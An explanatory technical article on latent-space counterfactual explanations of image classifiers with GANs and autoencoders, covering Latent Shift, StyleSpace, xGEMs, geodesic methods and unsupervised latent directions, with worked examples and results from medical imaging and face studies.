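# Latent-space counterfactual explanations of image classifiers with generative adversarial networks

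## What a counterfactual image shows that a heatmap cannot

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that scores an image for each of several classes, such as cat or dog, or normal or abnormal chest X-ray. The scores depend on millions of numerical weights learned in training, so the people who use the classifier often cannot tell which features of an image produced a given score. In a latent-space counterfactual explanation, a second neural network, the generator, redraws the image with some feature altered until the classifier's output changes, and a person compares the two pictures. A common use is to check whether the classifier depends on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but that the classifier's makers did not intend it to use.

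Most counterfactual methods that use generative adversarial networks (GANs), a type of image generator introduced in 2014, date from 2018 to 2024. Newer generators now produce higher-quality images. In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) name diffusion models, which form an image by removing noise in many small steps, as the current leaders for realistic counterfactual images. They still built their own method on a GAN, partly for its speed.

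### Where and how

Heatmaps, or saliency maps, are a more common kind of visual explanation than counterfactual images. They overlay an image with colours that show how important each pixel is to the classifier's output. The simplest method takes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel (how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter) and plots its absolute size. Integrated gradients, a common variant, adds up such gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Both methods show only where the important pixels are.

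According to *Explaining in Style* (2021), the Google paper that introduced the StylEx method, heatmaps help to find which object in a photograph contributed to a classification, but they work poorly for properties that have no specific location, such as size and colour. They also don't show how a highlighted region would have to change to alter the classification. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction between the "where" and the "what", which includes texture, shape and size.

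In one case, Lang and colleagues found that a chest X-ray classifier's score for "abnormal" depended partly on exposure, which affects the whole film. A heatmap for this classifier might highlight the lungs, the heart or most of the frame, but no colour on it would represent exposure. If it highlighted the lungs, a radiologist could easily conclude that the classifier responds to lung tissue. Two versions of the same patient's film that differ only in exposure, each printed with its score, make the cue obvious.

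Properties of the whole image, such as contrast, can greatly affect the output of these classifiers. *Pulmonary abnormality screening on chest x-rays from different machine specifications* varied the contrast of the test images and measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random abnormal x-ray above a random normal one. One model scored 0.943 at a low contrast setting and 0.636 at a high one, while random guessing would score 0.5.

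A heatmap that kept the sign of the raw gradient could hint at a uniform cue like exposure. But the gradient describes only a very small change, and no viewer can look at tens of thousands of plus and minus signs and picture a larger heart or a coarser texture. *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (Cohen, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) also reports that the gradient maps of chest X-ray classifiers are speckled, a defect that users typically treat with blur.

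*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) compares two face classifiers, one for "big nose" and one for "pointy nose". Counterfactual images had shown an inverse relationship between their outputs, but three gradient-based methods produced nearly the same heatmap for both, centred on the nose. Although this is a single example, it isolates the problem well, because the heatmaps showed which region mattered but not that changing it affected the two outputs in opposite ways. *GANMEX* (2020) adds a case with apples and oranges, in which standard heatmaps often highlighted the edges of the fruit or the background, which suggested that shape or setting mattered more than colour. This evidence is weaker because the researchers assumed that a reasonable classifier would use colour.

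### Two demands on a counterfactual image

A counterfactual image is an altered version of an input image for which the classifier gives a different output. It supports statements such as "had the pupils been larger, the score for cat would have been ten points lower". The alteration must change little in the image beyond what is needed to change the output.

A useful counterfactual image must do more than change the classification. Any image that does so is in principle a counterfactual explanation, as *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out, but its quality depends on how close it stays to the original. A photograph of an unrelated dog differs from a photograph of a cat in many ways besides its class, so comparing them doesn't show which cue changed the classification.

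Closeness between images is hard to define. A shift in exposure alters every pixel of an X-ray but looks like one change to a person, while a small tumour alters few pixels and may determine the whole diagnosis. So He and Gori ask for changes that are semantically minimal and interpretable, and for an image that is realistic. Pixel distance measures none of these properties, which causes problems for the most direct method.

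### Why the pixel gradient is not enough

The direct method, which needs no generator, computes the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the other class's score, and repeats until the prediction flips. The result is an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged to a person but that the classifier assigns to a different class. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) uses this procedure to illustrate the idea of a minimal change that alters a decision.

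A change too small to see can alter the classifier's score a lot because the effects of many pixels add up. If every pixel moves by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, that sum has 65,536 terms. Cohen and colleagues describe the affected pixels as spurious ones that happen to influence the output.

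*Explaining in Style* rejects adversarial examples as counterfactual explanations because people cannot interpret the faint noise patterns in them or relate those patterns to cats, dogs or lungs. Such an explanation is not false, since the classifier does respond to the noise.

The usual remedy is to apply the classifier's gradient to the input of a generator, which then produces the altered image. A generator that has learned to produce only plausible X-rays cannot easily produce faint noise, so the change has to be in something that varies among real X-rays, such as heart size. This makes the change easier to interpret, but the explanation now depends on the generator as well as the classifier.

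### How a GAN learns to produce images

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other and compared them to counterfeiters and police. The generator G takes a vector z of random numbers and turns it into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and estimates the probability that it came from the training data. Both networks train on one quantity:

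V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, over real images x in the first term and over random vectors z in the second. Training adjusts D to make V large, by scoring real images near 1 and generated ones near 0, and adjusts G to make V small. It alternates between one or more steps for D and one step for G. The gradient for G runs back through D, so each generated image yields a correction for the features that marked it as a fake.

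In theory, if the networks have unlimited capacity and the discriminator D reaches its optimum in every round, the generated images come to follow exactly the distribution of the training data, and D returns ½ everywhere. Real networks have no such guarantee. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that the generator G may collapse many values of z onto the same image, which makes the images less diverse. The training objective V also has no term for the classifier to be explained later. A lesion a few pixels wide can decide a diagnosis and still do little to help D separate real images from generated ones.

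The latent space is the set of vectors z, and the range of G is the set of images it can produce. Neighbouring vectors usually give similar images. Goodfellow and colleagues, for example, gradually turned one handwritten digit into another by moving z along a straight line. A latent direction is a fixed vector added to z to change an attribute, such as the age of a face. Other attributes often change too, so a face made older may also gain glasses. This effect, called entanglement, is the main reason so much of the GAN work on explanation uses one particular architecture.

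### From input vector to style coordinates

That architecture is StyleGAN2, which *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) introduced. A small stack of fully connected layers first converts z into an intermediate vector w. For each layer of the generator, a learned affine transformation (a matrix multiplication plus an offset) then converts w into one style value per channel. A channel is a grid of numbers that records how strongly some pattern is present at each place in the image. Each style value scales the convolution weights that act on its channel, and a further rescaling, called demodulation, keeps single channels from growing out of proportion.

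Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) named the space of these values StyleSpace in *StyleSpace Analysis*. Each value is called a style coordinate. For images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, w has 512 dimensions and StyleSpace has 9,088. To compare the spaces, they generated faces from 500,000 random vectors and labelled them with classifiers for 40 facial attributes. They kept the 31 attributes that occurred often enough and measured disentanglement, the degree to which each latent dimension captures a single attribute. The scores, out of a maximum of 1, were 0.31 for z, 0.54 for w and 0.75 for StyleSpace.

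Single coordinates can be very specific. In the face model, separate coordinates control whether an ear is visible, what shape it is and whether it has an earring. Wu and colleagues found 1,871 coordinates that each consistently affect one region of the picture. Another 3,040 belong to the blocks that convert channels into colours, and all of these alter the image as a whole. However, the scores come from portraits and from attributes that already had a trained classifier. Retinal photographs and X-rays may have no such set of attributes to check against.

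### Bringing in a real image

An explanation usually concerns a particular photograph, but a GAN turns latent vectors into images and has no built-in way to find the vector for a given image. One solution is to adjust a latent vector step by step until the generated image resembles the photograph. A faster one is to use an encoder E, a network that maps a real image x to a latent vector from which the generator G can redraw it. The redrawn image, before any edit, is called the reconstruction. It never matches the original exactly, and the classifier may score it differently. The reconstruction gap is the difference f(x) − f(G(E(x))), where f is the classifier's output. If the gap is large, the explanation starts from an image that the classifier scores very differently from the photograph.

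A plain autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses the image into a latent vector, and a decoder, which redraws the image from that vector. A decoder is simply a generator paired with an encoder. The two networks train together to redraw the image as accurately as possible, instead of competing as the networks in a GAN do. Cohen and colleagues chose this design because GANs train slowly and unreliably. Without a discriminator, training does less to reward sharp images, so fine detail tends to blur.

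The VQ-GAN in *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2020) encodes an image as a grid of vectors, then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook before decoding. *Global Context with Discrete Diffusion in Vector Quantised Modelling for Image Generation* (2021) likens training the codebook to k-means clustering, with the entries as cluster centres. The loss compares images by perceptual features instead of raw pixels, and a discriminator evaluates the result patch by patch. When a counterfactual method makes a small edit to a latent vector, the image does not change if the nearest codebook entry is still the same.

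### Two networks, two kinds of error

In all these designs the classifier receives an image produced by the generator, so the score under each picture is f(G(z)). The picture therefore depends on both networks, although the viewer wants to learn only about the classifier.

Let g be the gradient of f with respect to the pixels, and J the matrix of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every latent coordinate. By the chain rule, the gradient of f with respect to z is Jᵀg. A small step along this gradient changes the image in proportion to JJᵀg, whereas the pixel method changes it in proportion to g.

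Suppose an X-ray consists of three numbers: exposure, heart width and the visibility of a chest tube. The classifier's score is twice the exposure plus the tube visibility, so its gradient is g = (2, 0, 1). The generator has one latent coordinate, which raises exposure and heart width by equal amounts because the two rose together in its training data, and it never produces tubes. A small latent step that raises the score then changes the image in the direction JJᵀg = (2, 2, 0). The viewer correctly sees that exposure matters, but also sees a larger heart, which has no effect on the score, and gets no sign that the classifier uses the tube.

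The first kind of error, a missing cue like the tube, can affect every image. *Explaining in Style* reports a test on retinal photographs in which changing up to ten style coordinates of a standard StyleGAN2 did not flip the classifier's decision on any image. The generator had collapsed to healthy retinas. When the researchers trained the generator with the classifier's output, the changes flipped the decision on 100% of the images.

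The superfluous heart is the second kind, a change that appears although the classifier ignores it. A flipped prediction does little to rule this out, as the work of He and Gori shows. Their generator swaps whatever distinguishes two sets of images, such as brain scans with and without tumours, without using a classifier. Yet a separately trained classifier assigned the intended class to 93.9% of the swapped brain scans in one version of the method. He and Gori consider this independence a strength because they want to avoid the classifier's biases, but it is a drawback for anyone trying to find those biases, since the images would look the same whichever visible differences the classifier relied on.

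The flip rate, the share of images whose predicted class changes after the edit, therefore reveals a missing cue only if the prediction cannot be flipped without that cue. In the three-number example, changing the exposure alone can flip the prediction, so the tube would go unnoticed and readers would mistake the larger heart for part of the reason.

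## Moving along the classifier's gradient with Latent Shift

Latent Shift, which Cohen and colleagues published in 2021, is one of the simplest methods that send a classifier's gradient through a decoder. It was intended as a drop-in replacement for heatmaps. Earlier counterfactual methods often trained the generator and classifier together, so they could not explain an existing classifier. Latent Shift works with any trained classifier and any autoencoder for the same kind of image, as long as both are differentiable, meaning that a gradient can pass through them.

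### From one X-ray to a short video

Let f be the classifier's score for one finding, such as an enlarged heart, and let E and D be the encoder and the decoder. The method then has six steps:

1. The encoder maps the X-ray x to a latent vector z = E(x).
2. The decoder redraws the X-ray as D(z), and the classifier scores the redrawn image.
3. Backpropagation gives the gradient of this score with respect to z. It has one entry per latent coordinate, which is the rate at which the score rises as that coordinate grows.
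4. The method adds a multiple λ of the gradient to the latent vector: z_λ = z + λ ∂f(D(z))/∂z.
5. The decoder turns the new vector into an altered image, D(z_λ). A small positive λ raises the score and a small negative λ lowers it.
6. A search finds a suitable range of λ, and the images from that range become the frames of a short video.

The method computes the gradient only once, at the unaltered z, so all the frames lie on one straight line in latent space. The search moves λ in steps of 10 and stops if the score reverses direction. Cohen and colleagues chose a range in which the score falls by 30% at one end and rises by only 5% at the other, because the findings looked clearest when the video removed them. The useful range of λ differs from one decoder to another, so its values have no fixed meaning.

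For comparison with heatmaps, the method can reduce the video to a single map. It takes the absolute difference between each frame and the reconstruction, and keeps the largest difference at each pixel. The map shows where the image changed but, unlike the video, not how. Because the frames are compared with the reconstruction rather than the original X-ray, the map does not show which details the autoencoder lost.

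Latent Shift follows the classifier's own gradient, so two classifiers usually produce different videos of the same X-ray. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) also moves the latent vectors of chest X-rays in an autoencoder, but along directions for user-defined concepts. A given classifier may not use these concepts in its decision.

The original Latent Shift uses an ordinary autoencoder with 4,608 latent coordinates instead of a GAN. The autoencoder was trained on four public X-ray collections with a loss that penalizes squared and absolute pixel differences. Later work uses the same method with a VQ-GAN. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* applies this version to faces and subtracts the gradient until the classifier's output has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise. It aims for a drop of 0.6 because an image that barely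 crosses the decision threshold of 0.5 often shows too little change.

### How the decoder weights the gradient

As before, g is the pixel gradient of the score and J is the decoder's matrix of derivatives, known as its Jacobian. For X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels and 4,608 latent coordinates, J has 50,176 rows and 4,608 columns. The latent gradient is Jᵀg, so Latent Shift moves z by λJᵀg. If the move is small, the decoder behaves almost linearly, and the image becomes

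D(z + λJᵀg) ≈ D(z) + λJJᵀg

The score changes by the product of g with this image change:

gᵀ(λJJᵀg) = λ‖Jᵀg‖²

The squared length ‖Jᵀg‖² is positive whenever at least one latent coordinate affects the score, so a small enough positive λ raises the score. Both J and g change over larger moves, so the method has to search for λ and check the score.

The Jacobian J affects the image change twice. It scales the gradient during backpropagation from the pixels to the latent vector, then scales the resulting latent step when the decoder produces the new image. Suppose a decoder has two latent coordinates, one for the width of the heart and one for a faint line at the edge of the lung, and J = diag(3, 0.1). A unit step in the first coordinate then changes the image thirty times as much as a unit step in the second. If the classifier is equally sensitive to both features, so that g = (1, 1), the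 latent gradient is (3, 0.1) and the image changes by λ(9, 0.01).

In the image, the heart changes 900 times as much as the line, although the classifier gives both features the same weight. A viewer would see only the heart grow. Even if the classifier were a hundred times as sensitive to the line as to the heart, with g = (1, 100), the image would change by λ(9, 1), so the heart would still change nine times as much as the line.

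The same holds for a realistic Jacobian. Its singular value decomposition separates the image changes the decoder can make near z into perpendicular patterns. Each pattern has a singular value σ, which measures how strongly the decoder responds to a step in the matching latent direction. Multiplying g by JJᵀ scales the part of g along each pattern by σ² and removes any part perpendicular to all of them.

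This weighting makes the pictures legible. Realistic images occupy a thin, curved region in the space of all possible pixel values, called the data manifold. Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, show that a latent step shrinks the part of the gradient that points away from this manifold, which is where adversarial noise mostly lies. Their analysis covers invertible generators, for which every image has exactly one latent vector. *Diffeomorphic Optimization* (2026) proves a related result, that gradient descent in latent space equals gradient descent on the data manifold up to corrections quadratic in the step size. Experiments by Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2023), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, support this account. Across five image datasets, including X-rays of pneumonia, gradient explanations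 matched human perception better when they ran along the data manifold.

However, a legible explanation is not necessarily faithful to the classifier. The factor σ² suppresses noise, but it equally suppresses a faint line that a radiologist would recognise and that the classifier uses. Such a line may have a small σ only because it covers few pixels.

The factor also depends on how training happened to scale the latent coordinates. If one unit of the second coordinate in the example had the effect that thirty units have now, J would be diag(3, 3), and both features would change equally. The decoder could still produce exactly the same images, and the classifier would not change.

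### Overlap with expert masks

Cohen and colleagues tested Latent Shift on three chest X-ray classifiers, all with the DenseNet-121 architecture. XRV-all was trained on seven datasets and XRV-mimic_ch on only one. The third, from the company JF Healthcare, had once ranked first in a public X-ray competition. The researchers compared each explanation map with boxes or outlines that experts had drawn around the abnormality.

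The researchers measured overlap with intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. For each image, they kept the map's strongest pixels, up to the number in the expert's mask. Because the two regions are then equal in size, an IoU of 0.33 means that about half of the highlighted pixels fall inside the mask. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient heatmap that passes only positive gradients back through the network. The averages for XRV-all, over 80 images per finding, were as follows.

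| Finding | Classifier's AUC | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Latent Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Mass | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Lung opacity | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
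| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Latent Shift had the highest overlap for two of the six findings, and its lead for those two was far smaller than the variation between images. On this measure, it locates abnormalities about as well as a heatmap.

The most striking result is for pneumothorax, where the IoU was 0.02. Only about 4% of the highlighted pixels were inside the mask, yet the classifier separates X-rays with and without pneumothorax reasonably well. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the classifier may use spurious features, the masks may be wrong, or the classifier may detect some other condition that often accompanies pneumothorax. The decoder is probably not the cause, because the three heatmap methods don't use one and their overlap was just as poor.

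Overlap with a mask is a weak test of an explanation because the classifier may not use the marked region. If it relies on a shortcut elsewhere in the image, even a perfectly accurate explanation will have a low IoU.

Comparing classifiers avoids this assumption. For one X-ray with an enlarged heart, the map for the JF Healthcare classifier highlighted mostly the right side of the heart, while the map for XRV-all highlighted both sides. The image and the autoencoder were the same, so J was the same at the starting point, and the difference between the maps must come from the classifiers. Features that the maps share may still come from the decoder.

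### What two radiologists made of it

Cohen and colleagues also asked two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, to judge 240 positive predictions by XRV-all, half of which were false positives. The radiologists saw each prediction twice, once with three heatmaps side by side and once with the Latent Shift video and its map. Each time, they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5. A useful explanation should raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in false ones.

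For true positives, the average rating was 0.15 points higher with Latent Shift than with the heatmaps (p = 0.01). The standard deviation of the difference was 0.95, so the gain was small compared with the variation between ratings. For false positives, the rating rose by 0.04, a change that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.57).

Cohen and colleagues had expected lower ratings for the false positives. They took the result as a possible sign of overconfidence but noted that some labels may have been wrong. The study also compared a moving picture with still ones, so it can't separate the value of the counterfactual images from that of animation.

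In their written comments, both radiologists preferred Latent Shift to the heatmaps. One noticed that the highlighted area often followed the boundary of an abnormality instead of its interior, and that in some X-rays the classifier correctly predicted a mass but the explanation missed large masses.

The other radiologist was sure that the classifier sometimes predicted pneumothorax "just because there is a chest tube". Doctors insert these tubes to drain the air, so a tube predicts the label well in the training data but doesn't help find an undiagnosed pneumothorax. This fits the poor overlap with the masks. Cohen and colleagues suggest that images of 224 by 224 pixels are too coarse to show the thin signs of pneumothorax at the edge of the lung.

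The remark is still an expert's impression, not a measurement. A direct test would be to remove the tube from the image and have the classifier score the image again. It is also unclear whether the counterfactual images were needed, since a tube has a definite location that a heatmap can mark.

*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) reports the same experiment in more detail and adds no new readings. The benefit was greatest for masses, where confidence rose by 0.25 for true positives and fell by 0.15 for false positives, and for atelectasis, where it rose by 0.23 and fell by 0.03. In some false positives, the classifier had mistaken an implanted port, a small device under the skin, for a mass. The video showed the port shrinking, which made the error obvious.

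These two findings are the best of six, chosen after the results were known, and each figure is based on only 20 images and two readers. Each finding had the same number of images, so the averages for the other four must have been about +0.1 for both true positives and false positives. For those four, Latent Shift seems to have made the radiologists slightly more confident regardless of whether the classifier was right.

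### From single X-rays to CT scans

Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2025), in *Explaining 3D Computed Tomography Classifiers with Counterfactuals*, extended the method to CT scans, which consist of many slices through the body. They trained a VQ-GAN on about 1.4 million slices. The VQ-GAN encodes and reconstructs each slice separately, and the classifier scores the reassembled scan. Memory limits restrict the gradient to about ten slices at a time, so each counterfactual changes only one block of slices.

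The researchers began with a case where they knew the right answer. They took a network that outlines the lungs and used the total outlined area as the score to lower. The lungs in the altered scans shrank as expected, but only up to a point. The researchers think the VQ-GAN probably could not generate smaller lungs.

They then explained a classifier's score for pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung. Altering 77 scans with an effusion lowered their mean score from 0.24 to 0.15. This closed about half of the gap to scans without an effusion, which had a mean of 0.05, even though the researchers counted only the block of slices that lowered the score the most. In an example scan, the fluid visibly receded.

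This evidence supports the claim that fluid affects the score, which is narrower than Cohen and colleagues' conclusion that the classifier relies on appropriate features. The remaining half of the gap could come from fluid in other slices or from cues that the VQ-GAN did not change. The researchers acknowledge that their generator may be unable to alter some features and may entangle others, and that no clinicians have evaluated the images.

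### Recomputing the gradient at every step

A single gradient describes the classifier only near the starting image. Several related methods take many small steps and compute a new gradient after each one, so the path through latent space can curve. The oldest of them predates Latent Shift. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*, look for the latent vector z that minimises

L(x, G(z)) + λ ℓ(f(G(z)), t)

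The first term is the distance between the original image x and the generated image G(z). The second is a loss that stays high until the classifier f assigns the target class t. Here λ is the second term's weight, not a step length. The search starts from the original image's latent vector and ends when the predicted class changes. The generator can be a GAN with an added encoder or a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder returns a probability distribution over latent vectors instead of a single vector.

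Joshi and colleagues used the method to check whether a classifier of hair colour depended on gender. They trained one classifier on all the faces with black or blond hair in a set of celebrity photographs, and another on a biased selection in which everyone with black hair was male and everyone with blond hair was female. For each classifier, they altered photographs until the predicted hair colour flipped, then used a separate gender classifier to see whether the apparent gender had also changed. It had changed in 17% of the images for the first classifier and in 43% for the biased one.

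The difference is good evidence about the classifiers, because the generator was the same in both cases. It was especially large for blond women, whose apparent gender changed in 5% of the images with the ordinary classifier and in 50% with the biased one. Joshi and colleagues also noticed that the biased classifier led to larger changes in the background than in the hair.

The ordinary classifier's figure of 17%, or 46% among men with black hair, is harder to interpret. The classifier may have learned a link between gender and hair colour from the photographs. But a generator that has seen few blond men may also make a face more feminine whenever it lightens the hair, whatever features the classifier uses. The researchers could not have told these explanations apart if they had tested only the ordinary classifier.

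Some later methods drop the distance term. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) repeats the update z ← z + η∇f(G(z)), where η is a small step size, until the classifier's output reaches a chosen value. This method works with any ready-made generator that has a compact latent space and a way to encode images. Dombrowski and colleagues use the same update and stop at a chosen level of confidence. In both methods, only the starting point and stopping early keep the result close to the original.

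Recomputing the gradient corrects for the curvature of the classifier and the generator, but not for the weighting by JJᵀ, which applies again at each new point. In the two-coordinate example, a hundred small steps favour the heart over the faint line as much as a single step does.

### Measuring distance differently

The weighting arises because these methods treat unit steps in all latent directions as equally long, regardless of how much each step changes the image. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) measures the length of a latent step by the image change it produces. In the simplest version, this replaces the latent gradient Jᵀg with (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀg.

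In the example with J = diag(3, 0.1) and g = (1, 1), the latent step becomes (1/3, 10) and the image changes by (1, 1). The ratio of 900 to 1 is gone, and rescaling the latent coordinates no longer affects the outcome. However, the latent step is thirty times as long in the direction that changes the image least as in the other direction. For VAEs, the method therefore adds a term that penalizes steps where the decoder is uncertain, which helps to keep the path among realistic images.

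Pixel differences are still a poor match for what people see. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) measures distance with a third network, an image classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. Two latent vectors are far apart if the images generated from them cause very different activations in several layers of this network. A geodesic is a shortest path under such a measure.

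The method works on a whole path at once, using StyleGAN2 or StyleGAN3 as the generator. To explain why a classifier labels a photograph as a cat, it first encodes the photograph and an arbitrary picture of a dog. It joins the two latent vectors with a straight line and bends the line into a geodesic, keeping both ends fixed. It then lets the dog end move and adds a loss for the classifier under study, whose weight grows over time. At intervals it searches the path for the point nearest to the cat that the classifier already labels as a dog, and makes that point the new end.

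Zaher and colleagues compared their method with four others on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. REVISE, a 2019 method by Joshi and colleagues, minimises the same kind of two-part objective as xGEMs. Plain descent uses the update of Dombrowski and colleagues. Of the two Riemannian methods, one measures distance by pixels and the other by the features of the classifier under study. The semantic margin in the last column is positive if the altered images lie among real images of the target class in the feature space of a robust network.

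| Method | Flip rate | Pixel distance | Robust perceptual distance | Semantic margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 98% | 0.73 | 2.70 | −0.48 |
| Plain descent | 92% | 1.49 | 2.90 | −0.14 |
| Riemannian, pixels | 96% | 1.32 | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| Riemannian, classifier features | 94% | 1.45 | 1.75 | 0.05 |
| Perceptual geodesics | 95% | 1.14 | 0.31 | 0.74 |

The methods have nearly the same flip rate. REVISE has the highest flip rate and the smallest pixel distance, but Zaher and colleagues judged all the REVISE images they displayed to be adversarial examples. Using a StyleGAN2 generator therefore does not prevent adversarial changes, even though the generator has learned to produce realistic pictures.

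The large lead of perceptual geodesics in the last two columns is less surprising because the evaluation scores methods on the kind of closeness that this one was built to achieve. Zaher and colleagues did, however, use a different robust network for the perceptual distance than for the method.

The semantic margin also measures how much an altered cat resembles real dogs, which is not a property of the classifier. If a slight change in fur texture makes the classifier label a cat as a dog, Zaher and colleagues would count the image as a failure because the animal still looks like a cat. But that image could be the most informative of the set for someone who wants to know what the classifier depends on.

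## Searching a trained GAN for directions with and without the classifier

Latent Shift and related methods compute a separate path through latent space for each image. Other methods search for latent directions that work for every image. Their generator is an ordinary GAN trained without the classifier, and its weights stay fixed during the search.

A shared direction gives more general information about the classifier than a single gradient. If moving along it raises the score of thousands of images, the attribute probably matters to the classifier as a whole, and a person has to interpret the direction only once. But a 512-dimensional latent space contains infinitely many directions, and most of them change several attributes at once. Unsupervised methods select directions using only the generator and apply the classifier afterward, if at all. Guided methods use the classifier's output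 during the search.

### Directions from the generator alone

*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a cloud of points spreads the most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. PCA on z would be useless, because the random vectors z spread equally in all directions. For StyleGAN, *GANSpace* therefore drew a million vectors z, converted each one to the intermediate vector w, and ran PCA on the w vectors. BigGAN, which generates photographs in many classes, has no w, so *GANSpace* ran PCA on the activations of an early layer and used linear regression to find the direction in z that corresponds to each component.

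In the generators they examined, only about the first 20 components changed the viewpoint or layout. For faces, the first 100 components accounted for 85% of the variance and determined nearly all of the visible appearance. The other 412 adjusted shape and tone in ways that look small to a human viewer, but a classifier may still respond to them.

Many components mix attributes. One of the largest in the face model changes both head rotation and gender, although applying it only to the first three layers of the generator gives a purer rotation. Other attributes stay mixed even when the edit is limited to certain layers. For example, making a car sportier also puts it on an open road, which Härkönen and colleagues plausibly attribute to how marketing photographs show cars.

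Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, needed no samples at all. Their method, SeFa, uses only the weights of the generator's first step, which multiplies the latent vector by a matrix A and adds an offset b. Moving the latent vector from z to z + αn changes the result from Az + b to Az + b + αAn. The difference αAn does not depend on z, so it is the same for every image. SeFa looks for the directions n that make it as long as possible:

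maximise ‖An‖² subject to nᵀn = 1

The solutions are eigenvectors of AᵀA, the vectors that this matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. Each eigenvalue equals ‖An‖², so the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction that changes the first step's output the most. For StyleGAN, A consists of the matrices that convert w into style values, stacked vertically. The calculation takes less than a second. *OptGAN* (2022) describes SeFa as approximately PCA on the generator's weights, whereas GANSpace applies PCA to latent vectors.

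A direction can produce a strong response in the first step without visibly changing the image. Shen and Zhou showed ten annotators the top 50 directions for the first two layers of five generators. In each generator, only 9 to 15 of the 50 made an obvious difference, and about as many had a clear meaning.

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, looked for directions whose effects are easy to tell apart. They trained a matrix whose columns are the candidate directions, and a network called the reconstructor. The reconstructor receives two images, G(z) and G(z + εaₖ), where aₖ is the kth column and ε is a random step length. It then identifies k and estimates ε. Training adjusts both the reconstructor and the columns to reduce the errors, which encourages the columns to produce distinct image changes. *Interpreting Latent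 Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022) chose this method over one that requires orthogonal directions because it doesn't have that constraint.

Eleven assessors rated the directions. They counted a direction as interpretable if it had the same effect on different images and changed a single factor. For handwritten digits, 47% of the ratings of learned directions were positive, compared with 6% for random directions. For celebrity faces, the learned directions did no better than random ones (30% and 29%), and for BigGAN they did only slightly better than the coordinate axes (69% and 66%). How interpretable the directions are thus depends at least as much on the generator as on the search. The BigGAN search did find a direction that few people would have thought to look for, which whitens the background and leaves the main object unchanged.

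### Ranking the directions by their effect

None of these methods uses a classifier, so they find the same directions for every classifier. To connect the directions to a particular classifier, one can move a sample of images along each direction and sort the directions by the average absolute change in the classifier's output. Absolute values are needed because the same direction may raise the score of some images and lower the score of others. The average can still hide a strong effect on a subgroup. For example, Härkönen and colleagues found a makeup direction that had little or no effect on male faces.

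The ranking also has to come before discarding any direction. Suppose PCA on a face generator yields three directions, and the classifier estimates whether a person is old. The logit is the classifier's score before it is converted to a probability, and a logit of 0 corresponds to 50%. The numbers below are invented.

| Direction | Variance in latent space | Change in logit per standard deviation | Probability of "old" after one step from 50% |
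|---|---|---|---|
| Head rotation | 10 | 0.1 | 52% |
| Hair length | 4 | 0.3 | 57% |
| Glasses | 0.1 | 2.5 | 92% |

A user who keeps the top two components retains 14/14.1, or 99.3%, of the variance but discards the component for glasses. Ranking the two that remain puts hair length first, although it hardly affects the classifier. PCA coordinates are uncorrelated, so if the logit is a linear function of them, its variance is 0.1² + 0.3² + 2.5² = 6.35. Glasses contribute 6.25 of this, or 98%, despite accounting for less than 1% of the variance in latent space.

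Shen and Zhou encountered a real case of this, also with glasses. SeFa found no direction for glasses in a face generator, which they attribute to the presence of glasses not being a large variation. The best available direction changed a separate attribute predictor's glasses score by only 0.09, but changed its age score by 0.46 and its gender score by 0.55. InterFaceGAN, an earlier method that learns directions from labelled images, found a glasses direction that changed the glasses score by 0.24, but it changed the gender score more, by 0.37.

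Ranking all 512 components on 1,000 images is feasible, since it takes about half a million runs of the generator and the classifier. The ranking depends on the step length, however. Härkönen and colleagues report that the first ten or so face components work well up to two standard deviations from the centre, beyond which the images become unrealistic. They also report that a later component, which controls the roundness of the face, can work up to 20 standard deviations. A test at one standard deviation would therefore understate the effect that later components can have.

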